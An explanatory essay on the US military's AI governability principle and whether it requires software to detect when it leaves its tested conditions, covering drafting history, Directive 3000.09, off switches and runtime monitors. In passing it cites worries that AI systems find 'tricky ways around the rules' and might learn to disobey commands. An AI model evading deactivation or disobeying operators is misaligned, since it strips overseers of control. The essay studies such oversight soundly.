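# The governability principle for military AI and the question of runtime self-monitoring

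## What the principle says and the ideas needed to judge it

The governability principle is one of five ethical principles for artificial intelligence that the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) adopted on 24 February 2020. The department's announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, commits it to build AI that does its intended job and comes with both "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" and a means to "disengage or deactivate" fielded systems that behave in ways nobody intended. The principle applies to combat and non-combat functions. NATO in 2021 and a US-led political declaration in 2023 used nearly the same words.

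The principles still stand. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traces them from a February 2020 memorandum by the Secretary of Defense, through a reaffirmation in May 2021, to the department's current "Responsible AI" approach, which is meant to implement them.

Switching a system off is easier to picture and check than detecting unintended consequences, because someone sends the command and the system either stops or doesn't. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explained "governable" to reporters in these terms: "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, as PBS quoted him. His explanation leaves out detection, which is harder but necessary, because nobody can switch off a system for unintended behaviour that has gone unnoticed. The announcement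 does not define "unintended consequences", and its grammar leaves unclear whether the AI capability or the department must be able to detect them. On the first reading, the software itself has to detect them, while on the second, testers and operators could do so on its behalf.

The other four principles are "responsible" (personnel use judgment and stay responsible for AI), "equitable" (the department works to minimise unintended bias), "traceable" (the relevant people understand the technology and how its developers built it), and "reliable" (every capability has well-defined uses and is tested within them throughout its life).

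The "reliable" principle matters most here because of the words "within those defined uses". The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles supporting document*, a 2019 draft, used the phrase "domain of use", a convenient name for the stated conditions (sensors, places, weather, objects, tasks) for which developers designed and tested a system. Safety engineers call much the same thing the operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that nobody can assume safety guarantees hold outside that domain, and that in a complex environment it is hard to know when a system has left it. A system can therefore fully satisfy the "reliable" principle no matter what it does outside its domain of use.

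### A desert classifier over snow

A hypothetical surveillance aircraft has software that labels every vehicle its camera passes over. The developers trained the software on images of a desert in summer and tested it on similar images. Then the unit operating the aircraft moves north and flies it over snow. In one version of the example, the aircraft is unarmed and the labels go to an analyst's screen. In the other, the software selects targets for a weapon.

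Something close to this has happened. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video, began with footage from the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that algorithms which had become good enough in the desert dropped to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green. In Ukraine they failed on tanks and on objects in snow. Detection scores there fell to between 10% and 30%, and recovered only after the Americans had collected new satellite images and the vendors had retrained the algorithms. The Kyiv Independent cites a Bloomberg comparison: soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. (Both sets of figures come from Bloomberg or its reporter, so they don't independently confirm each other.)

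### Why the software always gives an answer

The labelling software is a classifier: a trained model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Suppose there are four, namely car, truck, bus and armoured vehicle. For each image the model computes a score $z_i$ for every category, and a standard last step called softmax turns the scores into shares:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

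The shares always add up to 1, and the software reports the category with the largest share. The formula has no term for "none of these".

Now the aircraft passes over a snow groomer, a tracked machine that flattens ski runs and does not appear in any desert image. If the four scores are 1, 4, 0 and 2, the label is "truck", with a share of 83%. If the image resembles all four categories much less, and the scores are −9, −6, −10 and −8, the label and share are still the same. Softmax keeps only the differences between scores, so any sign of a poor match in the low scores is lost. Engineers can add a category called "other", but the model has to learn that category from examples too, and no set of examples covers everything.

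*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) calls this way of working the closed-set assumption, and notes that a model with no extra mechanism cannot identify inputs very different from its training data. The share that softmax produces, often called the model's confidence, is not a safe substitute for that mechanism, because it can be high even when the model is wrong. In 2021, according to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting system reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time in real conditions. "It was confidently wrong," said Daniel Simpson, then a major general in Air Force intelligence.

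### What changes when the snow arrives

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It comes in two kinds, and the snow flight involves both. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the correct label for a given input, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. For example, snow changes how a truck looks in an image, but the correct label is still "truck". In semantic shift, a kind of object appears that is missing from the model's list of categories, as the snow groomer was.

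Covariate shift alone can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured this on overhead radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The images came from the dataset in *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which was collected across five kinds of terrain. Shaya trained a modern image network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil. It identified the vehicle correctly in 96.8% of held-back images from those two scenes, but in only 22.8% of images from factories, city streets and woodland.

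Shaya then repeated the training with the vehicles blanked out. From the ground alone, the network still reached 75.6% accuracy on the familiar scenes, but only 6.9% on the new ones. With the surroundings blanked out instead, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8%. So the network had learned the ground along with the vehicles, and this made it less accurate on new ground. These are radar images with no snow in them, but a camera network trained only on sand could learn the sand in the same way.

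Another of Shaya's experiments is relevant to the lack of a "none of these" answer. The network's training images showed 30 vehicle types from the viewing angle used in the test, but showed the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network identified those ten correctly 9% of the time and mislabeled 89.5% of their images as one of the other 30. Shaya calls such errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence.

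Snow also degrades the image itself. Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues (2023), in *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)*, filmed cars from a drone in northern Sweden and trained standard detectors on the footage. Even with snow in its training data, one detector found only about a third of the cars in the test frames. Retouching the training images to simulate more varied conditions raised that to just under half. Recognising snow is a separate and easier problem than recognising vehicles in it, so software that could do only the first could still warn that its vehicle labels had become unreliable.

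### Software that notices

Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, is the automatic recognition that an input is unlike the training data. A novelty detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it flags, and its false flag rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. Moving the threshold to improve one rate generally worsens the other.

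A runtime monitor is any component that checks a system's inputs, internal state or outputs while the system operates. It can be a novelty detector or something much simpler. Shaya proposes a monitor that doesn't require a better network. The radar's viewing angle is always known, so the software can compare it with the angles in the training library and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. The aircraft could likewise check its position and the date against its domain of use, and flag a winter flight in the north before analysing any images. That check would miss an unfamiliar vehicle in the desert in July. Once a monitor raises a flag, the system needs a fallback, meaning a simpler or safer behaviour to switch to, such as withholding the label.

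A novelty detector may not flag the snow. Researchers disagree about what such a detector should catch. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the convention that it should flag only new kinds of object. Under this convention, known objects in changed conditions count as familiar because a classifier should be able to handle them. The detector should therefore flag the groomer but not the snow-covered truck, even if the classifier misclassifies the truck. Hodge and colleagues want detectors to catch both new kinds of object and changed conditions (covariate shift), such as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night.

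Changed conditions can also make the detector miss new objects. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested existing methods on photographs in which familiar and unfamiliar objects had undergone the same change, as they would when the weather changes. It measured the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. For methods that rely on information about the training data, this fell to around 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Over snow, such a detector might no longer distinguish the groomer from the trucks.

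### Which failures each safeguard would catch

Suppose that in ordinary desert footage the classifier mistakes one pickup in ten for an armoured vehicle. Testing before fielding can reveal this, because testers know the right answers and can count the errors. A novelty detector would not be expected to flag these images, because they are all familiar. Testing in snow would also reveal the classifier's trouble there, but its stated use is summer desert, and testing within that use would satisfy the "reliable" principle. Testers also can't always get the images they need. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* notes that pictures of pedestrians and streetlights from many angles are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles.

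Now suppose the label is right, the desert is familiar, and the truck is carrying wounded people to a hospital. An accuracy test would record no error and a novelty detector would not react, but an operator who understands the scene might stop the attack. Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times they always leave the final strike decision to a human operator, and one said this was to protect civilians.

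The operator is in a weaker position over snow. A box marked "truck, 83%" looks the same whether or not the software is working properly, and a vehicle that the software misses has no box at all. The operator may not know that all the training images showed desert. Another risk is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even against contradictory information. The pace of targeting also makes checking harder. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, reports that the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, has a capacity of 5,000 targets a day, up from about 1,000 before it included large language models. That is about one every 17 seconds around the clock. Many people share the work, but Manson thinks the ability to verify or cross-check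 is eroding.

Runtime self-monitoring addresses the case in which conditions have changed since the tests and nothing on the screen shows it. It would not help with the misread pickups or the truck full of wounded, and it would sometimes miss the snow or flag ordinary sand. But it can act on the first bad image. That speed may not matter much on the unarmed aircraft, since an analyst can find and withdraw a wrong label hours later. On the armed aircraft, the first visible sign of unintended behaviour may be a strike on the wrong vehicle, and switching the system off then can only prevent further mistaken strikes.

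Officials said in 2020 that the department would not field systems that failed to meet the principles, although Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020) also quotes Shanahan as "not suggesting enforcement at the beginning". It therefore matters what counts as meeting the governability principle. A program office with thorough desert tests, an attentive operator and a working off switch could argue that these together already provide the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. A stricter reader would answer that the aircraft's software must have that ability. The 2020 sentence allows either reading, so the question is whether the principle, or any concrete standard written to carry it out, requires the software to recognise the snow.

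## What the drafters asked for and what the adopted texts kept

The Defense Innovation Board, which drafted the governability principle, wanted software to recognise when it had left familiar conditions, at least in dangerous uses. The Board, a group of outside experts chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, advises the Defense Department but does not speak for it. It spent 15 months on the project, consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. It approved its *AI Principles* on 31 October 2019.

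Three later texts reuse the Board's sentence on governability. The Department of Defense adopted a modified version in February 2020, and NATO included its own version in an AI strategy in October 2021. In February 2023 the US State Department published a political declaration of non-binding guidelines for military AI. *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, lists its clauses. The United States then negotiated changes with other governments, and the governability clause is worded quite differently in the final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, from November 2023.

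| Text | Who or what has the ability to detect | What to detect and avoid | Response | What triggers the response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | "DoD AI systems" | "unintended harm or disruption" | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" |
| Department of Defense, February 2020 | AI capabilities or the department | "unintended consequences" | "disengage or deactivate" | "unintended behavior" |
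| NATO, October 2021 | Not stated; AI applications "will allow for" it | "unintended consequences" | "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" | "unintended behaviour" |
| Declaration, February 2023 | "military AI capabilities" | "unintended consequences" | "disengage or deactivate" | "unintended behavior" |
| Declaration, November 2023 | Not stated; states "implement appropriate safeguards" | "unintended consequences" | "respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating" | "unintended behavior" |

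### The argument over the off switch

The Defense Innovation Board changed its governability sentence during the meeting that approved it. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) and FedScoop's *Defense Innovation Board debuts AI ethics principles for defense* both preserve the earlier wording, in which AI systems would be able to detect and avoid unintended harm "and disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that misbehaved. That wording did not mention people. Breaking Defense read it as requiring military AI to diagnose its own faults, and objected that this would take an awareness of self and surroundings that existing AI lacked.

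Danny Hillis, a computer theorist on the Board, had a different objection. He said AI systems find "very tricky ways around the rules", and he wanted every system to have a reliable way for a human to deactivate it. According to Defense Daily (2019), Schmidt proposed a compromise that would let either a human or an automatic system deactivate it. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that the discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'", that technical difficulties made it harder, and that the vote was unanimous.

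The amendment changed only the part about stopping a system. The wording still gave the ability to detect harm to the AI systems. But Michael McQuade, who led the project for the Board, told reporters afterwards that someone needs a method to detect unintended behaviour and deactivate the system, and that whether machines or people do it is "probably not as relevant" as the general principle.

Milo Medin, a Google vice president on the Board, did want automation, but he didn't think the supervising system had to be AI. He told Breaking Defense that conventional software with if-then rules could monitor the AI, or that hardware could make some actions physically impossible. Old fighter planes had a similar mechanism that stopped the machine guns from firing while a propeller blade was in the way. In Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*,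 Medin describes a separate system, perhaps on its own processor, that would keep the AI software from ever doing certain things.

This largely answers the complaint that the Board was asking for self-aware machines. Enforcing a rule against releasing weapons outside a set area requires no self-awareness. But such rules catch only what the people who wrote them thought to forbid. Suppose the armed aircraft is inside its permitted area and labels a snow groomer "truck". Both the area and the label are allowed, so Medin's supervisor would not intervene unless someone had also written a rule for winter conditions.

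The word "escalatory" reflects the failure the Board worried about most. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* describes this failure as a weapon learning to carry out attacks nobody approved and so escalating a conflict. The Board modelled its proposed remedies on stock-exchange circuit breakers, and included limits on how much force a system may use and several layers of authorisation. Brookings reads the Board as moving beyond reliance on human decision-makers, towards systems that disengage automatically when they begin to deviate from their intended behaviour.

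### What the Board's explanation adds

The Board explained its sentence in the longer supporting document. It expected AI systems to fail, sometimes in surprising ways, and concluded that it is "crucial" to engineer them to be governable when they move outside their domain of use. So the Board meant this principle to cover systems operating outside that domain, which its "reliable" principle left out.

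For this, the Board wanted developers to work out how a system might fail, including through an adversary's manipulation, influences nobody had modelled, and changes the system makes to itself. It wanted them to understand the particular system's characteristics, such as how its environment affects it and how well people can supervise it. It also called for designs that allow safe interruption, isolation and self-monitoring. It included self-monitoring because people cannot always be in the loop, given "the scale of interactions, time, and cost".

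The Board's most specific demand comes a little later. It wrote that, depending on the risk of the task, "AI systems need to know when they do not know something", and must be able to detect when they shift outside their intended domain of use. Some systems should then ask a human operator for guidance, which the Board called "reach-back", and others should halt. The unarmed aircraft could withhold its label and pass the image to an analyst, while the armed one could stop selecting targets. This is a demand for runtime self-monitoring, although the Board did not use that term. Testing before the flight could establish the limits of the domain, but only monitoring during the flight can detect that the aircraft has crossed them.

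Footnote 93 limits the demand. The Board considered it important for high-risk purposes in less mature application areas, and less important for low-risk situations and mature areas. The armed aircraft over snow clearly belongs in the first group, since a wrong label may kill someone and the software has no record in snow. The unarmed aircraft is harder to place, because a wrong label does less damage but the snow is just as new. The footnote doesn't cover low-risk uses in immature areas or high-risk uses in mature ones. A developer could also argue that vehicle recognition as a whole is mature because it works well in the desert, and so avoid the demand in the case where the system needs it.

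The Board separately recommended that the department's Joint AI Center classify AI uses by ethical, safety and legal risk, which might have settled such cases. But it asked for systems that detect when they leave their domain only in the explanation, not in any of its twelve recommendations.

In footnote 85, the Board explained why it did not require an off switch that always works. It noted that the military already uses systems without AI that nobody can stop or recall after a certain point. An artillery shell in flight is one example. The Board wrote that a higher bar for AI could constrain the department, although it did not think it unreasonable to worry that AI might learn to disobey commands, or that rival AI systems might set each other off as trading programs do in a "flash crash". The principle therefore does not guarantee that someone can stop every system at every moment. This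 makes detection more important, because if a weapon cannot be recalled after a certain point, a monitor on it is useful only if it flags a problem before then.

In footnote 84, the Board also defines "harm" to include both injury to people and damage to the department's infrastructure, communications, or ability to conduct operations and make decisions. Under that definition, a screen full of mislabeled vehicles could count as harm even if nobody fired.

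### What the department changed in 2020

Lieutenant General Shanahan attributed most of the differences between the draft and the adopted principles to lawyers. He said the final language kept "the spirit and intent" of the Board's recommendations, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*.

Air Force Times singled out the removal of "human or automated" as possibly contentious, since the Board had argued over whether to require a human means of deactivation. The edit also removed the explicit automatic option, leaving an ability to disengage or deactivate with no indication of who or what uses it. The loss of "escalatory" matters less because "unintended behavior" covers escalation, but readers no longer learn which failure the Board feared most.

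Replacing "harm or disruption" with "consequences" widened the principle and made it harder to implement. A developer can list the harms a system might cause and design a check for each, but an unintended consequence could be nearly anything, including something harmless or welcome.

The lawyers also made two changes to the neighbouring "reliable" principle that affect the snow flight. The Board had wanted each system to have a well-defined "domain of use", but the department promised well-defined "uses". The aircraft leaves its domain when it flies over snow, but a use may be just a task, such as labelling vehicles, which the aircraft is still performing there. The Board had also wanted assurance of "robustness", which in engineering usually means that performance holds up when conditions change. The department replaced this with "effectiveness". The adopted principles therefore omit both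 the boundary that the Board wanted systems to watch and the word for performing well outside it.

The department didn't reject the Board's explanation. In Breaking Defense's *DoD Adopts AI Ethics Principles*, Shanahan called the Board's 66-page study "a tremendous starting point". He said the principles were deliberately broad because technology changes and he did not want to restrict the department. Officials, he said, now had to translate them into implementation guidance. The demand that systems detect when they leave their domain thus became advice that officials could follow or ignore when writing later guidance.

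### NATO and the political declaration

NATO's governability principle restores a reference to people. Under it, AI applications "will allow for" three things, the first of which is "appropriate human-machine interaction", a phrase with no counterpart in the American principle. The phrase is vague, and it is weaker than Hillis's proposal because interaction need not include the power to shut a system down. When the department's principles came out in 2020, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman complained in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that the word "appropriate" is "open to a lot of interpretations". She was talking about the American promise of appropriate judgment, but her complaint applies equally to NATO's phrase.

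NATO also made disengagement and deactivation examples of possible steps. This is a sensible change because switching a system off is sometimes the wrong response, and the wording leaves room for milder steps such as withholding a label. In its reliability principle, NATO replaced the department's "effectiveness" with "robustness", though it limited the testing to defined "use cases".

*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in an international law journal, describes the political declaration as an international version of the American and NATO texts. The declaration's February version is the clearest of these texts on detection. Under it, states should build military AI capabilities "so that they possess the ability" to detect and avoid unintended consequences. "They" most naturally refers to the AI capabilities. States should also add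 other appropriate safeguards against serious failures, which they may borrow from ordinary military systems or civilian AI.

In November, safeguards became the main requirement, with detection as one example. Under the new wording, states should implement "appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures", such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. A government could choose different safeguards and still follow the text.

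The introduction changed in the same direction. In the February version, the U.S. Department of State (2023) wanted the measures "applied across the life cycle" and listed best practices for development, deployment *and* use. The November version says "at relevant stages" and refers to development, deployment *or* use. Lawfare considered the loss of a clause on human control over nuclear weapons far more important than the other changes it discussed, which it saw as either improvements or exceedingly minor. For runtime detection, though, the November rewording is a loss, because it makes detection one option among several instead of something every military AI system should have.

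Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons who was involved in developing the declaration, has confirmed that the final clause is this flexible. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a 2023 commentary, he and the military lawyer Chris Jenks explain that the safeguards may operate at the design or development stage as well as in operations, and that they should be stricter where a failure would be more serious. Their example, however, is a runtime monitor, the AI-enabled monitoring and self-destruct system on some space-launch vehicles, which reacts much faster than a person watching from the ground.

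Summaries of the declaration have obscured the change. A description that Steene and Jenks quote mentions deactivation but not detection. Defense.info's *The U.S. Department of Defense and AI* lists a guideline that systems "have the ability to detect and avoid unintended behaviors", which is closer to the February text. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by late November 2023, and the text they endorsed was the looser version.

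The declaration's monitoring clause covers AI that continues to learn or update after fielding, and is meant to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The February version required a monitoring process for such systems, while the November version makes monitoring one way to meet the goal. The clause does not apply to the aircraft's classifier, which does not learn in flight and is the same model over the snow as over the desert. If the aircraft had a self-learning classifier and a novelty detector, the clause might protect the detector from being damaged by an update, but it would not require anyone to install a detector.

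### Who has to do the detecting?

The department's 2020 sentence can be read as requiring the AI system itself to detect unintended consequences while it runs (the system reading) or as allowing testers and operators to do it (the department reading).

The grammar favours the system reading, though not decisively. The department will design and engineer AI capabilities to fulfil their functions "while possessing the ability" to detect unintended consequences. The capabilities have this ability if "possessing" goes with "fulfill", and the department has it if "possessing" goes with "will design". The first reading is more natural, because "fulfill" is nearer and because it would be strange for the department to promise an ability that it has while designing things. The Board's draft avoided this ambiguity because its subject was "DoD AI systems". The lawyers introduced it by making the department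 the subject, though Shanahan's remark about spirit and intent suggests that they were not trying to move the duty to the department. When the State Department reworked the sentence three years later, it also gave the ability to the AI.

The rest of the sentence gives the department reading some support. "Possessing" also governs the ability to disengage or deactivate "deployed systems", which sounds like something people do to a system from outside. If people can possess that ability, they can possess the other one too. But this objection to the system reading is weaker than it looks, because the Board used "AI system" for an overall system that contains an AI component. A separate monitor of the kind Medin described would be part of that overall system, and could detect trouble in the AI component and shut it down.

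The drafting history partly supports each reading. In its explanation, the Board asked for systems that detect when they leave their domain, which is hard to reconcile with a duty that rests only on testers and operators. But McQuade had no preference between people and machines, and the department never adopted the explanation. Officials also presented the principles largely in terms of existing practice. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper linked them to the military's "rigorous testing and fielding standards", and Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, said they would guide testing and fielding.

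The department reading is hard to apply to the cases that worried the Board. The supporting document warns that layered AI systems have so many possible states that testing them thoroughly "may in fact be impossible". If testing within defined uses were enough, the detection clause would also add nothing to the "reliable" principle. The reading therefore has to rely on supervision, as does *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), which treats a human in the loop as an important aspect of governability for software that supports human analysts. The paper also requires the system to be traceable enough for the user to understand its results and their consequences, but the analyst who sees "truck, 83%" over both snow and sand lacks that understanding.

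The system reading is too demanding if it covers every system and every unintended consequence. The principles apply to all the department's AI, and Steene and Jenks count payroll and recruiting software among military AI capabilities. The Board's footnote would have exempted most such software from monitoring its own boundaries, but the adopted sentence has no footnote. No monitor could detect every unintended consequence, such as an attack on the correctly labelled truck full of wounded people.

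The most reasonable interpretation is therefore that people can do the detecting where they have the time and information, and the system has to do it where they don't. This comes close to the Board's own approach, and it would require a runtime monitor on the armed aircraft. But it depends on reading the Board's explanation into a sentence that the department left open. A program office could choose the department reading without contradicting the adopted text.

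NATO's wording makes the department reading easier to defend, because an application can "allow for" detection that somebody else carries out. But if the display looks the same whether the labels are good or worthless, and the operator has no other sign of trouble, the application hardly allows for detection. In that case, NATO's wording still seems to require the software to provide at least a warning, or a record of conditions that a person could check in time.

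Even if the system reading is accepted in full, the adopted texts do not require novelty detection. They refer to consequences and behaviour, which are a system's outputs, whereas snow changes its inputs. A developer could install a monitor that rejects implausible results, such as a truck moving at 300 kilometres an hour, and claim that it detects unintended consequences. That monitor would not catch a parked snow groomer that the classifier labels a truck. Only the Board's explanation requires a system to detect that it has left its domain of use, and none of the later texts repeats this requirement.

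## Finding out which rules bind a given system

To find out whether its aircraft must recognise snow, a program office first has to establish which texts apply to that aircraft. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, makes parts of the governability principle mandatory for some systems and does not cover others. In June 2026 the President ordered that the current version, dated January 2023, be rewritten within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, and in early December it was still unclear whether the department had issued the new text. Anyone applying the directive should therefore check the date on the copy posted by the department's Directives Division.

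### Is it a weapon system?

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its successor, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the design, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It excludes unarmed platforms (paragraph 1.1.b(2)), autonomous systems that are not weapon systems (1.1.b(7)), cyber tools, mines and unguided munitions. The directive therefore does not cover the unarmed aircraft.

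This boundary depends on what carries the software. Under the directive, the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon include identifying potential targets and cueing them to an operator, so a classifier on an armed drone is covered even if it only draws labelled boxes for the operator. If the same classifier flies on an unarmed aircraft, and an analyst uses its boxes to pass coordinates to an artillery battery, the directive does not cover the aircraft, although a wrong label could kill the same people.

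A more worrying case would be early-warning software that sorts radar and satellite signals into missile launches and harmless events, and reports the launches to a command centre. A false alarm could start a war, an extreme form of the escalation that the Defense Innovation Board feared. But the directive does not apply to a classifier that only reports, because it is not a weapon. It would apply if the same classifier triggered an interceptor missile, since the classifier would then be part of a weapon system.

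*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software kill chain, which links finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system. That definition could bring the analyst's screen under the directive. Until the department adopts such a definition, the unarmed aircraft must satisfy the 2020 principle, which also covers non-combat functions, but not the directive's more specific duties.

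### Is it autonomous?

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not.

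The armed aircraft is semi-autonomous if the operator picks out one convoy and sends the weapon against it, and autonomous if the operator draws a box on a map and the aircraft attacks any armoured vehicle it finds there. A "fire and forget" missile, which finds its own way to the target after launch, counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that make it likely the seeker will detect only the selected targets. The same missile could therefore change category depending on how crews use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update and describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

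Both kinds of weapon must meet the directive's design and testing rules. In general, only autonomous weapons also need senior approval, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve at the first stage, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval, mainly defensive ones that fire at objects such as incoming missiles while an operator supervises. An aircraft that hunts vehicles would not qualify for that exemption.

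A modified weapon needs a new review if its intended operational environment differs so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. A version of the armed aircraft retrained for snow could well need one. Flying the unchanged desert version over snow is probably not a modification, but another rule covers it. Combatant commanders, the senior officers in charge of operations, must use these weapons only in ways consistent with their design, testing and approval (2.12.a). If the tests and approval covered only desert, flying over snow breaks this rule. But a commander who doesn't know what the training images showed may not realise there is a problem.

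### What a covered weapon must do in operation

The directive comes closest to requiring runtime self-monitoring in paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b). A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing, so the duty to respond clearly falls on the system. The Defense Innovation Board similarly wanted a system outside its domain of use to halt or ask a human for guidance.

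A weapon can only respond to a broken constraint if something detects the break. A clock and satellite navigation are enough to check limits on time and area. If the constraint is "bare ground only", the aircraft needs some way to recognise snow, or at least a check on its position and the date. So the directive requires a kind of runtime monitor, but one that checks only the limits people have set. If the instruction is to attack military trucks in a certain valley before noon, the aircraft could destroy a snow groomer there at eleven o'clock without any of its checks failing. To prevent this, the program office would have to turn "conditions like those in the training images" into a constraint that the weapon can check.

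The paragraph also sets no minimum detection rate for the checking and no time limit for stopping. It requires testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons behave this way.

The directive requires the operator's interface to provide transparent feedback on system status and clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions. This does not guarantee that someone can recall the weapon at every moment, and the Board had also declined to demand such a guarantee. The standard is higher for weapons that the directive classes as "operator-supervised", whose operators must be able to intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A reviewer could reasonably argue that system status includes whether the weapon is still in conditions it was tested for, which a box marked "truck, 83%" does not show. But the directive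 does not define "status", and a program office could answer that a display of fuel, position and weapon state is enough.

Another duty applies only to autonomous weapons that go through senior review. Before fielding, the reviewers must verify that the weapon has a monitoring regime to catch and deal with changes in the "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that might lead to failures (4.1.d(2)). Engineers call a change in data inputs distribution shift, so the requirement covers the snow problem fairly directly. But it doesn't require the weapon to do the monitoring itself. A team that studied recorded images once a month would count as a monitoring regime, but it would identify the snow weeks too late, perhaps after several strikes.

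The directive puts more weight on repairing a weapon than on having it give a warning. Tests must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new input data. Tests before fielding must also show that they can do this fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found in operations. Project Maven's vendors handled Ukrainian snow in roughly this way, retraining after the scores had fallen sharply. Retraining only after a failure is tolerable for a system that just finds objects in images, but much less so for one that fires.

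The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. This also waives the check that a monitoring regime exists, but not the testing rules or the duty to stop or seek input.

### The principle inside the directive

Paragraph 1.2.f repeats all five ethical principles and requires any AI in these weapons to be consistent with them. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon must check at the first stage that plans for consistency exist, and at the second that deployment and use will be consistent. The governability principle therefore has more force over the armed aircraft than over the unarmed one, because senior officials can refuse to approve a weapon that fails it. But the directive copies the 2020 sentence without clarifying it, so both the system reading and the department reading remain possible.

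The glossary helps a little by defining an "unintended engagement" as force used on people or things that the commander or operator never meant to attack. For weapons, this is the most important kind of unintended consequence. The strike on the snow groomer clearly fits this definition. A developer can count unintended engagements in a trial, which is hard to do with "unintended consequences" in general.

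Three paragraphs require officials to make the principles testable. The under secretary for research and engineering must work with the department's chief digital and AI officer to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles (2.3.d). Paragraph 2.8.b gives the AI officer the same joint task, and 2.8.c adds a duty to issue policy and guidance on how requirements and testability are defined for AI-enabled systems. These orders would be unnecessary if testers could already work from the principles as written. The orders set no deadline, and the department's test guidance is the place to check whether the officials ever published the requirements.

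Until such requirements exist, a program office can comply with paragraph 1.2.f by writing a plan and persuading the reviewers that it is adequate. One office could include a novelty detector in its plan while another with a similar weapon leaves it out, and the directive gives reviewers no basis for rejecting the second plan.

### What Human Rights Watch objected to

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reviewed the directive three weeks after it came out. It accepted that the department was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns the weapons raise. It also noted that the new version did not radically change the old one.

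The department agreed that the directive had changed little, and thought this was right. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who explained the revision to the press, had told Breaking Defense in 2022 that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. The department presented the 2023 version as setting requirements for these weapons. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that an unnamed official expects AI to play a growing role in a range of systems, and that officials recognise they will need to update the policy as the technology matures.

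The directive's wording gives the critics some support on accountability. The department writes the rules, reviews its own weapons and can waive the review. The central requirement, that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, has never had a clear definition. "Minimizing" failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". The department has a fair reason for this, since the only way to rule out every wrong strike is never to fire. But the directive gives no number for what is acceptable, and leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

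### How binding is each text?

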